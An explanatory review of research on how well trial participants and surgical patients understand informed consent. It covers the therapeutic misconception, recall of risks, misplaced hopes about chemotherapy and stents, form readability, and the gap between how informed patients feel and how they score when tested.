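Take the nature of the study (74.7%), voluntary participation (74.7%) and the freedom to withdraw (75.8%), and imagine 1,000 participants who match these averages. Then 253 don't know that it is research, 253 don't know that they could have refused, and 242 don't know that they can leave. If these are all different people, 748 are missing something and only 252 understand all three. If instead the gaps fall on the same people as far as possible, 253 are missing something and 747 understand all three. In general, for shares a, b and c, the share J who understand all three must satisfy

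a + b + c − 2 ≤ J ≤ the smallest of a, b and c,

and J cannot fall below zero. If understanding one item made no difference to the chance of understanding another, J would be 0.747 × 0.747 × 0.758, or about 42%.

The true share is probably above 42%, because people who miss one item tend to miss others. Less education, for example, was associated with poorer understanding of both the nature of the study and the freedom to withdraw. Adding randomisation, which 52.1% understood on average, lowers the possible range for understanding all four items to between 0% and 52%. The share would be 22% if the items were independent. These figures are only illustrative, because the four averages come from different sets of studies and may not match any real group of participants.

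Testing the same people on everything would show directly how much they understand. The Argentine arthritis researchers in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review came close to this by grading the overall knowledge of 105 participants as high in 14.3%, intermediate in 58.1% and low in 27.6%.

### A review that later papers misquote

*Informed consent: how much and what do patients understand?*, a 2009 review by Falagas, Korbila and colleagues, does not report that about half of participants understand every component of informed consent. Tam and colleagues and Pietrzykowski and Smilowska both make that claim and attribute it to the review.

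Falagas and colleagues searched for articles from 1961 to 2006 and included 30 on consent to clinical research. Participants showed adequate understanding of the aim of the research in 14 of 26 studies, randomisation in 4 of 8, voluntary participation in 7 of 15, withdrawal in 7 of 16, risks in 8 of 16 and benefits in 4 of 7. These figures range from 44% to 57%, but they are percentages of studies, not of participants.

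If reviewers call understanding adequate when at least 80% of a study's participants have it, the share of studies with adequate understanding can differ from the share of participants who understood. For example, if 90 of 100 people understand randomisation in one study and 70 of 100 do in another, 50% of the studies show adequate understanding, although 80% of the participants understood. Each count also covers a single component, so it doesn't measure how many people understood everything.

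The mistake led Tam and colleagues to explain a difference that may not exist. They suggest that their figure of around 75% for several components is higher than the earlier 50% because they included only clinical trials, left out patients with cognitive deficits and weighted their studies. Those choices may well matter, but their figure is a share of participants and the earlier one is a share of studies, so the two would differ anyway.

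### Evidence since 2013

In January 2024 PLOS One published a newer pooled estimate, an updated meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues, but the journal's editors retracted it on 3 June 2025. In *Retraction* (2025), they explain that the article was one of a series of submissions that raised concerns about possible manipulation of the publication process, which cast doubt on the validity and origin of the results. All the authors either did not respond directly or could not be reached. The editors do not identify a particular wrong number, but readers can't rely on any of the figures, and papers published before the retraction may still repeat them.

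Faisal and colleagues' 2026 review summarised the studies in words, without calculating an average, so Tam and colleagues' figures appear to be the latest sound pooled estimate. The studies behind those figures are now more than a decade old.

Individual studies since then have also found mixed understanding. Researchers in Sweden questioned men with prostate cancer who had decided whether to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy. Of the 100 men they approached, 43 had joined and 57 had declined, and 80 answered. According to *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* (2025), more than 80% were right on six items, including randomisation, but fewer than half were right on five others, which covered risks, insurance and the unproven nature of the trial. Randomisation may be easier to grasp when chance decides between an operation and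 radiation than between two identical tablets.

Most people in clinical trials seem to know that they are in a study. *Fragmented understanding* (2023) reports that every participant interviewed in Ho Chi Minh City knew this, but their understanding of the rest varied, and many could not say which of their consultations had included the consent. *Patients' knowledge about their involvement in clinical trials* (2022), a survey at several hospitals, found that around 5% to 10% of enrolled patients did not know they were in a study, and about 24% had simply trusted the doctors' decision to enrol them.

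Some comprehension scores are high. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent* (2026), a randomised trial of electronic consent, 86.4% of 884 people answered at least five of seven questions correctly. The figure covers only people who agreed to take part.

People also bring their own ideas about research to the consent conversation. *Understanding and Attitudes toward Cancer Clinical Trials among Patients* reports a national Irish survey of cancer patients, who had not necessarily joined a trial. In it, 39% thought treatment in a randomised trial is not assigned by chance, and another 24% did not know. A recruiter often has to correct a wrong belief, which can be harder than teaching a new fact.

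### The therapeutic misconception

Appelbaum, Roth and Lidz coined the term "therapeutic misconception" in 1982. The idea came from research into how well participants understood a randomised trial of a psychiatric drug, according to a summary in *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* from ASAHP, an American association of health-profession schools. The misconception is more specific than not knowing what randomisation means. A patient can read that a computer assigns the tablets and still assume that the clinic has arranged for her to get the right one.

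Cho and Magnus (2007), in *Therapeutic misconception and stem cell research*, point out that the term "therapeutic misconception" has been used in two ways. It first described a confusion, among researchers as well as participants, between the goal of research, to gain knowledge that applies to people in general, and the goal of care, to look after one patient's health. But researchers documented it as a collection of misunderstandings about randomisation, placebos, risks and benefits. Studies that report how common it is may therefore be measuring different mistakes.

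Tam and colleagues counted participants as having the therapeutic misconception if they were unaware that success was uncertain, and by this measure about 38% had it. This would include a woman who knows that a computer picked her tablet but doesn't realize that the drug may fail. It would miss a woman who knows that the drug may fail but thinks her doctor picked it for her, which is the misconception in its original sense.

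Asking who decides which treatment a patient gets is more precise. *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research* describes two experiments in which people read one of several consent forms for an invented trial, then answered a multiple-choice question about how patients' treatments would be chosen. Depending on the form and the experiment, between 22% and 48% answered that a doctor would decide based on what was best for each patient. Fewer people would probably have given that answer to an open question.

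Researchers also measure the therapeutic misconception with statements that participants accept or reject, and with a questionnaire called the Therapeutic Misconception Scale. One study that plans to use the scale is *The effect of animated consent material on participants' willingness to enrol*. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China*, a review of 20 years of research, cites a survey in which over 70% of participants agreed with a statement that the reviewers took as a sign of the misconception. This figure is hard to interpret, because patients may have agreed that a trial offers the best treatment when their doctors had offered nothing else. In a survey of 170 participants cited in the same review, 55.9% said that their doctors had given them no alternative to the trial.

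### How the misconception differs from optimism

Suppose that researchers tell patients in a phase I cancer trial that about 5 in 100 will see their tumour shrink. Four patients could be equally cheerful about joining, for different reasons:

| What the patient thinks | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "They chose this dose because it suits my cancer" | Therapeutic misconception |
| "About half of us will get better" | Therapeutic misestimation, a wrong idea of the chances |
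| "5 in 100 will, but I'm more likely to than the others" | Unrealistic optimism, unless she has a good reason |
| "5 in 100 will, and I hope I'm one of them" | Hope, with no mistake |

The first patient misunderstands what the researchers are doing, and the second has a number wrong. The third understands both but doesn't think the average applies to her, much like the arthritis patients who knew that other people might get the placebo. To detect unrealistic optimism, an interviewer has to ask the patient about both the average participant and herself, then compare the answers.

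*Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (Heynemann and colleagues, 2024) describes how the bioethicists Horng and Grady separated misestimation from misconception. They held that misconception is always an ethical problem, while the importance of a misestimation depends on its size and on the patient. One example is a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a new drug will damage the nerves in her fingertips. The same mistake would matter less to someone who doesn't need her fingers for her work.

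Some trials adjust the odds as they go, so that later participants are more likely to get whichever treatment has worked better so far. Meurer and colleagues argued that this could offset the misconception by bringing the trial closer to what participants think it is. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* objects that the misconception is about individual care, so the trial would have to adapt to each participant's own needs. If the migraine trial adjusted its odds, a woman might have a 70% chance of getting the better tablet instead of 50%, but nobody would have considered her headaches in setting the odds. She would be better off, but she would still be wrong to think that the tablet had been picked for her.

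### Is it a misunderstanding or hope?

A patient with advanced cancer who says that she expects a phase I drug to help her may be trying to stay positive, or saying what she thinks a good patient should say, rather than estimating her chances. Interviews with seriously ill trial participants partly support this view. Most joined because they hoped to benefit, but their accounts more often distinguished hope from expectation than showed that they had misunderstood the trial. They talked about trying everything and trusting the experts. If this view is right, some of the people whom questionnaires identify as having the misconception already understand what they have joined, and repeating the facts to them will change nothing and may seem cruel.

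This explanation works much better for statements about chances than for statements about procedure. Hope can lead a patient to say "I think it will work", but it doesn't explain why she would say her doctor chose her tablet. Mistakes about procedure may also affect decisions. In the experiments with invented trials, 94% of people who were wrong about both what the study tested and how patients got their treatment were willing to enrol a family member, compared with 65% of those who got both right. The misunderstanding may not have caused the willingness, since people who read the form carelessly may also agree more easily. The decisions were also hypothetical, as no one had a sick relative to enrol.

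An interviewer could partly separate hope from misunderstanding by asking a patient how many of the next 100 participants will benefit, what she expects for herself, what she hopes for, and who decided which treatment she would get. If she answers that five will benefit, that she probably won't, that she hopes for a cure, and that a computer chose her treatment, she is hopeful and has understood the trial.

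## How much do patients understand and remember about surgery and other treatment?

Reviews of the surgical studies give little support for the idea that surgical patients understand more than trial participants, even though they don't have to grasp randomisation or placebo. The 2009 review by Falagas and colleagues covered 23 articles on consent to surgery as well as studies of consent to research. Surgical patients showed adequate overall understanding of the information in 6 of the 21 studies with relevant data (29%), and adequate understanding of the risks in 5 of 14 (36%). Research participants showed adequate understanding of the risks in 8 of 16 studies.

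These figures are again shares of studies, so they depend on how much understanding a reviewer calls adequate. If the share of patients who could name the main risks were 45%, 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% in five studies, four of the studies would meet a 50% threshold, but only one would meet an 80% threshold. Overall understanding is also harder to achieve than understanding of a single component.

A later review of 13 studies counted patients instead. The share who could recall the potential risks and complications of their procedure ranged from 21% to 86%, and older patients understood less. An average of such a wide range would be of little use to any particular hospital, and the reasons for the variation are easier to see in individual studies.

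### Two hospitals in poorer countries

Many doctors in India regard consent as a legal ritual that means little to patients who are poor or cannot read. Ray, Mehta and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of informed consent on patients undergoing gastrointestinal surgery*, tested this belief at a large hospital in New Delhi, with patients who had digestive surgery or a liver transplant from a living donor. A consultant explained the operation in the clinic. A senior trainee then explained it again in detail, usually the evening before surgery, in English or Hindi and with a close relative present. Five days after the operation, patients answered ten questions, mostly multiple-choice.

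Nnabugwu, Ugwumba and colleagues (2017), in *Informed consent for clinical treatment in low-income setting*, questioned patients at a teaching hospital in Enugu, Nigeria, who were waiting for major planned surgery. Surgeons had explained the diagnosis, the operation and its risks in a conversation four or five days earlier. The day before the operation, junior doctors asked the patients open questions and wrote down their answers, and a surgeon marked them.

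| | New Delhi | Enugu |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 414 | 369 |
| Time of test | Five days after surgery | The day before surgery |
| Type of question | Mostly choosing the best answer | Open |
| Knew the diagnosis | 94.2% | 78.3% |
| Knew the operation | 81.6% | 63.7% |
| Knew the risks | 55.6% (complete recall of complications) | 21.7% (at least one besides death) |

Patients in both hospitals knew their diagnosis best and the risks least. This makes sense, since patients have usually lived with their disease for some time and came to the hospital because of it, but may have heard about a complication only once. The gap between the hospitals is large, and widest for risks, although the Enugu patients had to name only one risk.

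Guessing could explain between a third and three-fifths of each gap. If the Enugu patients had chosen from four options, and those who didn't know the answer had picked at random, about 84% would have been right about the diagnosis, 73% about the operation and 41% about the risks. The calculation is rough, because it assumes four options and a single question on each topic. It also leaves out people who can't produce an answer but would recognise it, so the true effect of the question format may be larger.

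Timing probably helped the New Delhi patients too. By the fifth day they had had the operation and talked to the staff caring for them, and some may have learned about a complication because they had it. The Enugu patients could rely only on the conversation, and the doctors used the test to find out what to explain again before the patient signed the form.

Ray and colleagues left out 86 of their 500 patients because they were too unwell to answer. If none of the 86 could have recalled the complications fully, the share with full recall would fall from 55.6% to 46%, still about twice the Enugu result.

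The patients also differed in education. About 59% of those in New Delhi had a university degree, which is not typical of India, while 24% of those in Enugu had no more than primary schooling. In Enugu, 25.8% of the better-educated patients could name a risk, compared with 8.9% of the others. Even the better-educated group fell well short of the New Delhi patients, so schooling accounts for only a small part of the difference. Ray and colleagues also report that recall rose with education, but they count 248 patients with complete recall overall, 275 when they divide the same patients by age, and 329 when they divide them by education. They found the same direction of effect as the Nigerian study, but the size of the effect isn't reliable.

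The surgeons in the two cities may also have told their patients different things. In Enugu, the researchers labelled some answers "forgotten" and others, where the patient believed nobody had told her, "uninformed", but counted both as wrong. Nobody recorded the consultations. A patient whose surgeon never mentioned bleeding therefore got the same mark as one who heard about it and forgot. Nnabugwu and colleagues say that consent forms in most Nigerian institutions are generic and contain little information, so some patients who said they were uninformed may well have been right. To separate poor disclosure from poor recall, researchers would have to record each consultation and score the patient only on what the surgeon said.

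Another result from Enugu fits this explanation. Among the 250 patients who said the surgeon had dealt with their concerns satisfactorily, 28% could name a risk, compared with 8% of the other 119. Some surgeons may have explained more and so satisfied more patients, or patients who followed the explanation easily may have been more satisfied with it.

Nnabugwu and colleagues cite studies from richer countries in which 43.5% of patients in Germany and 22.1% in London could not recall any complication. The researchers attribute the difference to social and economic conditions. That is plausible, but no one can be sure unless the type and timing of the questions matched.

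In New Delhi, the people involved in liver transplants remembered more than other surgical patients. They had received a detailed explanation when doctors first assessed them and another the evening before surgery. They also faced a more serious and more expensive operation, which Ray and colleagues suggest may have made them listen more carefully. The study can't separate these two possible causes.

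### Testing patients right after the conversation

In *Limitations of informed consent in routine clinical practice*, Bär, Bock and colleagues (2025) questioned patients at Leipzig's university hospital soon after they had talked to an anaesthetist about an operation planned for the next few days. The patients had almost no time to forget what they had heard. They were asked to state, in their own words, the type of anaesthesia, at least one risk the anaesthetist had mentioned, and the alternatives they had discussed. Three of the researchers marked the answers independently.

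Of the 366 patients in the comparison, 197 (54%) were wrong about their type of anaesthesia, could not name a risk, or were wrong about the alternatives. This is a fairly demanding standard, since one wrong answer was enough to fail, but patients had to name only one risk. The comparison leaves out 135 of the 501 people who took part. If all of them had understood, the share with a wrong answer would be 39%, and if none of them had, it would be 66%.

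The anaesthetists could not tell which patients had understood. After each conversation they recorded whether they thought the patient had followed it, and they said yes for 94.4% of the patients who went on to make a mistake and 95.3% of those who made none. Most of the anaesthetists were junior, with a median of two years' experience, but those with more experience did no better at getting patients to understand. Longer conversations didn't help either, with a median of 17 minutes for patients who got everything right and 16 for the rest.

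Patients who made a mistake were older, with a median age of about 62 compared with 49, and less likely to have a job. All the patients and anaesthetists had agreed in writing to take part, so they knew that someone would check and may have taken more care than usual. If so, ordinary consultations go worse than these.

### Consent after an injury

People who need surgery after an accident have less time to decide and are often in pain. In *How to effectively obtain informed consent in trauma patients*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2019) found only eight studies of them, each with 48 to 142 patients. In one study, 40 injured patients and 41 patients who had planned bone or joint surgery answered a questionnaire the day after their operations. Recall of complications was 22.4% in the injured group and 62.3% in the planned-surgery group.

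However, the patients having planned surgery had also received a leaflet, while the injured patients had only heard an explanation, so the leaflet might account for the difference. In a Turkish study, both groups received spoken and written information. The injured patients were still more likely to recall no complications at all, and most of them had not read the consent form.

In a British study, researchers asked 50 people with a broken hip about their operation the day after surgery. Only 26% could correctly say which operation they had had, while 48% recalled the risks and benefits. Patients usually recall the operation better than its risks and benefits. The broken hip patients may have differed because surgeons treat a broken hip in several ways that sound alike to a patient. The researchers compared them with 50 people who had had a planned hip replacement, but the patients with fractures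 were older (79 on average, compared with 67), so age could explain much of the difference in recall between the groups.

Nearly all of this work concerns fairly stable patients with fractures, and only one of the eight studies took place in an emergency department. Lin and colleagues also point out that most injured people don't need surgery within minutes and can give consent, so doctors can't excuse poor explanations by treating every injury as an emergency.

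### Can chemotherapy cure advanced cancer?

A patient can remember a treatment's possible complications and still be wrong about what the treatment is for. In *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012) studied 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread at diagnosis. At that stage, chemotherapy can lengthen life by weeks or months and may ease symptoms, but it does not cure the cancer.

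Interviewers telephoned the patients, or relatives of those too ill to talk, four to seven months after diagnosis. They asked how likely the patient had thought it was, after talking with the doctors, that chemotherapy would cure the cancer. The possible answers were "very likely", "somewhat likely", "a little likely", "not at all likely" and "don't know". Among the lung cancer patients, 69% gave an answer other than "not at all likely", as did 81% of the colorectal cancer patients.

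The 69% and 81% include people who said "don't know", refused to answer, or thought a cure was only "a little likely", so they are not the shares of people who expected to be cured. Someone who put her chances at 1 in 1,000 might reasonably have chosen "a little likely". Most earlier studies asked patients whether the goal of treatment was to cure them or to relieve symptoms (palliation), and found that only a minority believed it was cure. A patient can correctly answer that the goal is palliation and still think she has a small chance of being cured.

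Some patients may also have known the truth and given a hopeful answer anyway, as some trial participants seem to do. Weeks and colleagues couldn't measure how many did this. But the patients weren't equally hopeful about everything. They rated a longer life as more likely than a cure, and between 20% and 30% told the interviewer that a cure was not at all likely.

This kind of mistake could change a patient's decision. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with advanced cancer were willing to put up with toxic drugs for a 1% chance of a cure, but not if the drugs could only lengthen their lives, even considerably. A man with those preferences who wrongly believes he has a small chance of being cured would accept months of nausea and hospital visits that he would have refused if he had known the chance was zero.

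Patients who rated their doctors' communication more highly were more often wrong about their chance of a cure. Of the lung cancer patients who gave their doctors a perfect score, 74% gave an inaccurate answer, compared with 61% of those who gave less than 80 out of 100. Among colorectal cancer patients, the figures were 85% and 72%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, race and other characteristics. Doctors who are frank about the outlook may seem like worse communicators, or hopeful patients may think well of both their doctors and their chances. The researchers did not record consultations, so they couldn't tell what the doctors had said.

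Race made a larger difference than communication. Among patients with lung cancer, 63% of white patients gave an inaccurate answer, compared with 79% of Hispanic, 82% of black and 88% of Asian patients. Education and income did not explain these differences. Weeks and colleagues think that culture affects what patients believe, how doctors talk to them about the outlook, or both. Patients treated in an integrated health care network, such as the hospitals for American veterans, were somewhat less likely to be wrong.

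The same research group later studied what patients with incurable lung cancer expected from radiotherapy. According to the medical blog Science-Based Medicine, the press reported that study under the headline "Many cancer patients expect palliative care to cure".

### What patients expect from a stent

People with stable angina get predictable chest pain, typically during exertion, because a heart artery has narrowed. In percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the artery, widens it and usually leaves a small mesh cylinder, called a stent, to hold it open. Trials in stable patients had shown that PCI relieves the pain but does not prevent heart attacks or deaths.

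In *Patients' and cardiologists' perceptions of the benefits of percutaneous coronary intervention* (2010), Michael Rothberg and colleagues surveyed 153 patients at one academic hospital. The patients had consented to an examination of their heart arteries and, if the cardiologist thought it necessary, to percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI). According to NEJM's *Patients Still Overestimate Benefits of Elective PCI* (2010), 88% of them thought PCI would reduce their risk of a heart attack, and 82% thought it would reduce their risk of a fatal one. The team also surveyed 27 cardiologists, most of whom believed that PCI would only relieve symptoms in such patients.

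So the patients misunderstood something that most of the doctors knew. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only 42% of the patients had angina that limited their activities. The other 58% may have had milder pain or none, so they had less to gain from a procedure that only relieves pain. Many of them probably agreed to it because they thought it would prevent a heart attack.

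Later studies found much the same at other hospitals. Researchers interviewed 991 patients with stable disease who were having PCI at ten American hospitals between 2009 and 2011. Chadwick (2014) reports in *Variation in patients’ perceptions of elective percutaneous coronary intervention* that these patients had a poor understanding of the benefits. In a more recent study, described in HealthDay News' *Does Informed Consent Before Heart Procedure Actually Inform?* (2019), most patients had unrealistic expectations of PCI, and more than 40% said they did not understand or remember the information they had received beforehand.

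Doctors are partly to blame for what patients misunderstand. In one analysis of conversations about the procedure, few cardiologists discussed the benefits that the evidence supports, and some overstated them. A patient who hears that an artery to her heart is narrow will naturally assume that opening it prevents a heart attack, unless somebody tells her otherwise. Her mistake about the stent's effect differs from the therapeutic misconception, because she is right that her doctor is trying to give her the treatment that is best for her.

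### Is it only forgetting?

Forgetting after the decision is often harmless, as it was for the woman with the narrowed neck artery who had already weighed her risk of a stroke. But a study that tested patients only after treatment can't show whether they forgot the information or never understood it. For example, Duke Health's *Half of Heart Patients Unable to Recall Details of Informed Consent* reports that 50% of patients could not recall specific risks or benefits six weeks after angioplasty (the procedure to open a heart artery) or bypass surgery. The New Delhi study and most of the trauma studies have the same weakness.

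Other researchers tested patients before treatment, when they could still change their minds:

| Patients | Time of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Major planned surgery, Enugu | Four or five days after the conversation | 21.7% could name a risk besides death |
| Anaesthesia, Leipzig | Right after the conversation | 46% were right on all three questions |
| Possible stent, one American hospital | After consent, before the procedure | 88% wrongly expected fewer heart attacks |
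| Surgery to clean a wound, Taiwan | Right after reading the information | Average score of about 62, presumably out of 100 |

The Taiwanese figure is for patients who received only written information in one of the trials that Lin and colleagues reviewed. *Assessing adequacy of informed consent for elective surgery by student‐administered interview* (2019) reports interviews that medical students held with patients who had consented to surgery but not yet had it. All the younger patients understood what the surgeon was going to do, compared with 80% of those over 65. Of the older group, 26.7% said they did not understand why they needed the operation. Understanding of the main complications was generally low.

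In that study, the time between consent and surgery made no difference. If patients had understood at first and gradually forgotten, those who waited longer should have done worse. This is only weak evidence against forgetting, though, because people forget a lot within the first hours and a study can miss a small effect.

Testing the same people twice is more informative because it separates what they forgot from what they never knew. Say that 60 of 100 patients can name a complication right after the consultation and 40 can still name it a week later. Of the 60 who fail the second test, 40 never knew the answer and 20 forgot it, so forgetting would explain a third of the failures. In an Irish study of people with wrist fractures, also in the review by Lin and colleagues, patients scored low when first questioned, and their average fell from 8.94 to 7.98 a day later. That drop of about 11%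 doesn't explain why their first scores were so low.

The evidence therefore suggests that many patients did not understand the information when they made their decision. It is strongest for the benefits of stents and for anaesthesia, because patients were tested soon after consent and before treatment. It is less clear for chemotherapy, because interviewers asked patients months later what they had believed at the time, and people tend to misremember their expectations.

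Forgetting can also do harm when treatment continues. A surgical patient decides once, but a patient on chemotherapy can stop after any round. If she understood in March that the drugs would not cure her but believes by June that they might, she may accept rounds she would otherwise have refused. Weeks and colleagues note that, on one view, patients without a lasting understanding that chemotherapy can't cure them have not given true ongoing consent. They add that the same mistake may keep patients from planning for the end of life.

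## Why is understanding low, and do patients notice?

Patients may misunderstand a treatment because the form is hard to read, because they are ill or tired, or because nobody told them the relevant fact. Researchers can test the effect of a form by randomly giving people different versions. They can't randomly assign illness or schooling, so for most other causes they compare groups that also differ in other ways.

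### Long forms in hard language

Consent forms for the large COVID-19 vaccine trials averaged more than 8,000 words, about 34 minutes of reading at a typical speed. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and a study that found the average form was written at an American 11th-grade level, for pupils of about 16 or 17. But 54% of American adults read below a sixth-grade level. *Understanding the small print* (Dodd, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) cites guidance that health information should suit a reading age of 11, roughly the start of sixth grade.

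Grade levels like these come from formulas. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, one of the most common, uses only the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A form with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 12.3, which corresponds to the last year of American high school. With 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word, it would score about 5.6. Adding 0.1 syllables per word raises the grade about as much as adding three words per sentence.

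In *Readability of Informed Consent Forms for Medical and Surgical Clinical Procedures*, García-Álvarez and García-Sánchez (2025) reviewed 26 studies that had applied readability formulas to 13,940 forms, and concluded that 76.3% were hard to read. The percentage probably refers to scores rather than forms, because most studies used several formulas and the reviewers also apply the same percentage to the studies. Some forms also look harder than they are. Many Turkish forms scored as difficult on formulas made for English but as normal on formulas made for Turkish.

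A readability formula doesn't measure whether the reader knows the words. In the migraine trial, "You may be randomised to placebo" would score at grade 6.4. "A computer picks your tablet by chance, and half of the people in the study get a tablet with no drug in it" would score at grade 8.3, although most people would find it much clearer.

Experiments give more direct evidence. In the trial by Emanuel and colleagues, people who read a form with simpler words and shorter sentences did better on a test than people who read the original. The simpler form was also shorter overall and had added tables, so we can't credit the improvement to the wording alone.

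In ordinary practice, the form's effect on understanding can be hard to see. In 2001 the team that developed the QuIC published a survey of 207 people who had recently joined cancer trials in Boston. Patients with easier forms scored only slightly higher on the QuIC (a correlation of 0.13), and chance could explain the difference. Almost half of these patients had talked to the staff for an hour or more, which may have made up for a bad form.

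### Legal protection

Emanuel and colleagues blame the failure to use simpler forms on excessive concern with legal protection among the companies that pay for trials, the hospitals that run them and the ethics boards that approve them. Many boards insist on their own standard passages, which average 463 words at an 11th-grade level and which nobody has tested on readers. The researchers used volunteers and an imaginary trial partly because, with real patients, the boards would have put these passages back.

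Consent to ordinary treatment has the same two purposes. Bär and colleagues describe the conversation before an anaesthetic as both a way to help patients decide and legal protection for the doctor. Patients and clinicians in interview studies reviewed in *The patient and clinician experience of informed consent for surgery* described some of the process as box-ticking, which many found bothersome but unavoidable.

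This evidence consists of interviews and the judgement of people who know the system. It helps explain why forms stay long, but it can't establish how much the legal wording reduces patients' understanding.

### Unread forms and missing explanations

Agozzino, Borrelli and colleagues (2019) reported in *Does written informed consent adequately inform surgical patients?* that 84.5% of surgical patients at nine hospitals in Campania, Italy, received a written form, and that every patient who received one signed it or had someone else sign. Because all the forms were signed, the signatures can't be used to tell which patients had read them.

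In a Canadian study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, 18% of participants admitted they had not read the whole information letter, and 10% admitted they had been afraid to ask questions. The true shares may be higher, since people don't like to admit either. In the Boston survey, the 84% of patients who said they had read the form carefully scored an average of 78.7, against 73.4 for the others. The gap shrank to about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for education and other differences. Reading carefully may well have helped, but careful readers probably also listen more carefully, which could explain part of the remaining gap.

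Other patients don't understand the risks because their doctors don't explain them. *Anesthesiologist to Patient Communication* describes a study of 91 consultations with parents whose children needed an anaesthetic. The anaesthetist mentioned no risks in 27 of them, made only a general statement about risk in another 23, and mentioned serious risks in four. As in Enugu, if these parents had later been tested, the results would have been recorded as poor understanding even where the doctors had not told them the risks.

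### Schooling, illness and memory

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information. None of the 14 studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed directly tested whether patients with higher health literacy understood their consent better, although low health literacy seems an obvious cause of poor understanding. Researchers usually record education instead of health literacy. In the Boston survey, patients with a college education scored 80.2 on average and the others 74.9. Patients who spoke only English at home scored about 10 points higher, after adjustment, than those who spoke another language, but only about ten patients spoke another language.

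Some readers also struggle with numbers. A participant in the migraine trial who reads that 1 person in 10 felt drowsy and 1 in 200 had liver inflammation may think the liver problem is more common, because 200 is larger than 10. Years of schooling would be a poor guide to who makes this mistake.

The effects of illness, pain and worry are harder to study, and the people most affected tend to be missing from the data. In the Boston survey, 75% of the patients who didn't reply had symptoms from their cancer, compared with 55% of those who did. Among those who replied, sicker patients and those with a worse outlook knew about as much as the rest. Tam and colleagues, by contrast, found that critically ill participants understood less. The results may differ because few people that ill fill in a questionnaire at home.

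In Leipzig, 17.3% of the patients who made a mistake needed physical help in everyday life, compared with 7.1% of those who made none, but the first group was also older. Patients who reported a psychiatric history did better than others. Bär and colleagues think this may be because they had more experience of hospitals. A Korean study found that healthy volunteers answered more questions correctly than patients, but most of the volunteers were in closely supervised phase I trials, while most of the patients attended outpatient clinics for later-phase trials. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that the effects of fatigue, depression and emotion on understanding remain unexamined.

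Patients forget some of what they are told. In one study that Bär and colleagues cite, an anaesthetist explained the complications to patients on the day of surgery. Two weeks later, a quarter could not remember any complication, and 37% could not remember the major risks. In the Boston survey, by contrast, patients who answered later did no worse. That survey used the QuIC, which tests general ideas, such as whether the treatment is unproven, and patients may remember those longer than a list of complications.

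### Unfamiliar ideas

People can learn an idea that is new to them. About 71% of the Japanese women in the screening study had never heard of randomised trials before they joined one, yet most of them knew that chance had determined their examination. In Boston, 48 of 53 patients in phase III trials knew about the random assignment.

People seem to have more trouble with ideas that conflict with what they expect from a doctor. In the Boston survey, 29% of patients thought researchers had already proved the trial treatment was the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Only 22 of the 50 patients in phase I trials knew the researchers were raising the dose to look for side effects. This goes against the experience of a patient whose doctors have always treated her for her own good.

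Her doctor may have the same misconception. The Boston team sent the same questions to the doctors and other staff who had obtained consent, and only 28 of the 61 who replied agreed that the main reason for cancer trials is to improve the treatment of future patients. Some may have disagreed with the question rather than misunderstood research, and four wrote that several answers depended on the context. Patients whose doctors scored badly did no worse than others, so the survey doesn't show that doctors pass the misconception on.

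### Do people know what they have missed?

Among the Boston patients, 90% were satisfied with the consent process. Patients rated their own understanding on Part B of the QuIC, with a median score of 89 out of 100. Yet 63% did not recognise that the trial might carry extra risk, and 70% did not recognise that the treatment was unproven.

Patients who rated their understanding higher knew slightly more. The correlation between self-ratings and test scores was 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both rank patients in the same order. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a patient in the more confident half would have about a 58% chance of being in the better-informed half, compared with 50% by chance.

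Other studies compare the share of people who felt informed with the share who actually were informed. The second row comes from a study of cancer trials cited in *Patients’ and physicians’ disagreement on patients’ understanding of clinical cancer trial information* (Dellson, Carlsson and colleagues, 2019), and the last row comes from *Assessment of the Factors Influencing the Patient's Comprehension of the Informed Consent*.

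| Participants | Felt informed | Did well when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, rheumatology trials | 51.4% rated their knowledge as high | 14.3% |
| Cancer trials | 72% said they basically understood the study | 35% |
| Japan, breast screening trial | 78.2% said they understood the risks | 14.1% (question on extra risk) |
| Injections and similar procedures for pain | 95.5% very satisfied with the consent process | 30.2% of the satisfied patients |

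In both the Argentine and cancer studies, at least 37% of participants must have felt well informed without doing well on the test, even if everyone who did well also felt informed. The pain study measured satisfaction, which isn't quite the same as feeling informed. All nine patients who wanted more information or hadn't followed the explanation understood poorly, but so did 134 patients who were very satisfied.

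The Japanese study suggests that people are more likely to notice that they don't know something than that they believe something false, since a false belief feels the same as a true one. About two-thirds of the women couldn't say who would pay for treatment if the trial injured them, and only 45% said they understood this topic, so many of them knew that they didn't know. When asked whether the trial carried any extra risk, nearly half chose the wrong answer and a third were unsure, but 78% felt that they understood the risks. The comparison is imperfect, since a woman could sensibly feel that she understood the risks of an ultrasound scan and still be unable to answer a question about *additional* risks correctly.

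### The Romanian study

*Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues, 2026), a Romanian study, compared perceived and tested understanding under more controlled conditions. The researchers recruited people through Facebook, WhatsApp and email, and analysed answers from 275 of them. Everyone read the same description of an invented diagnostic procedure, answered eight multiple-choice questions about it, and rated their own understanding from 1 to 5.

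The average test score was 6.81 out of 8, and the average self-rating was 4.22 out of 5. The two had a correlation of 0.35, a little stronger than in Boston. By the same reasoning as before, someone in the more confident half would have about a 62% chance of being in the better-informed half. People who said they were familiar with medical terms scored no higher than those who said they weren't.

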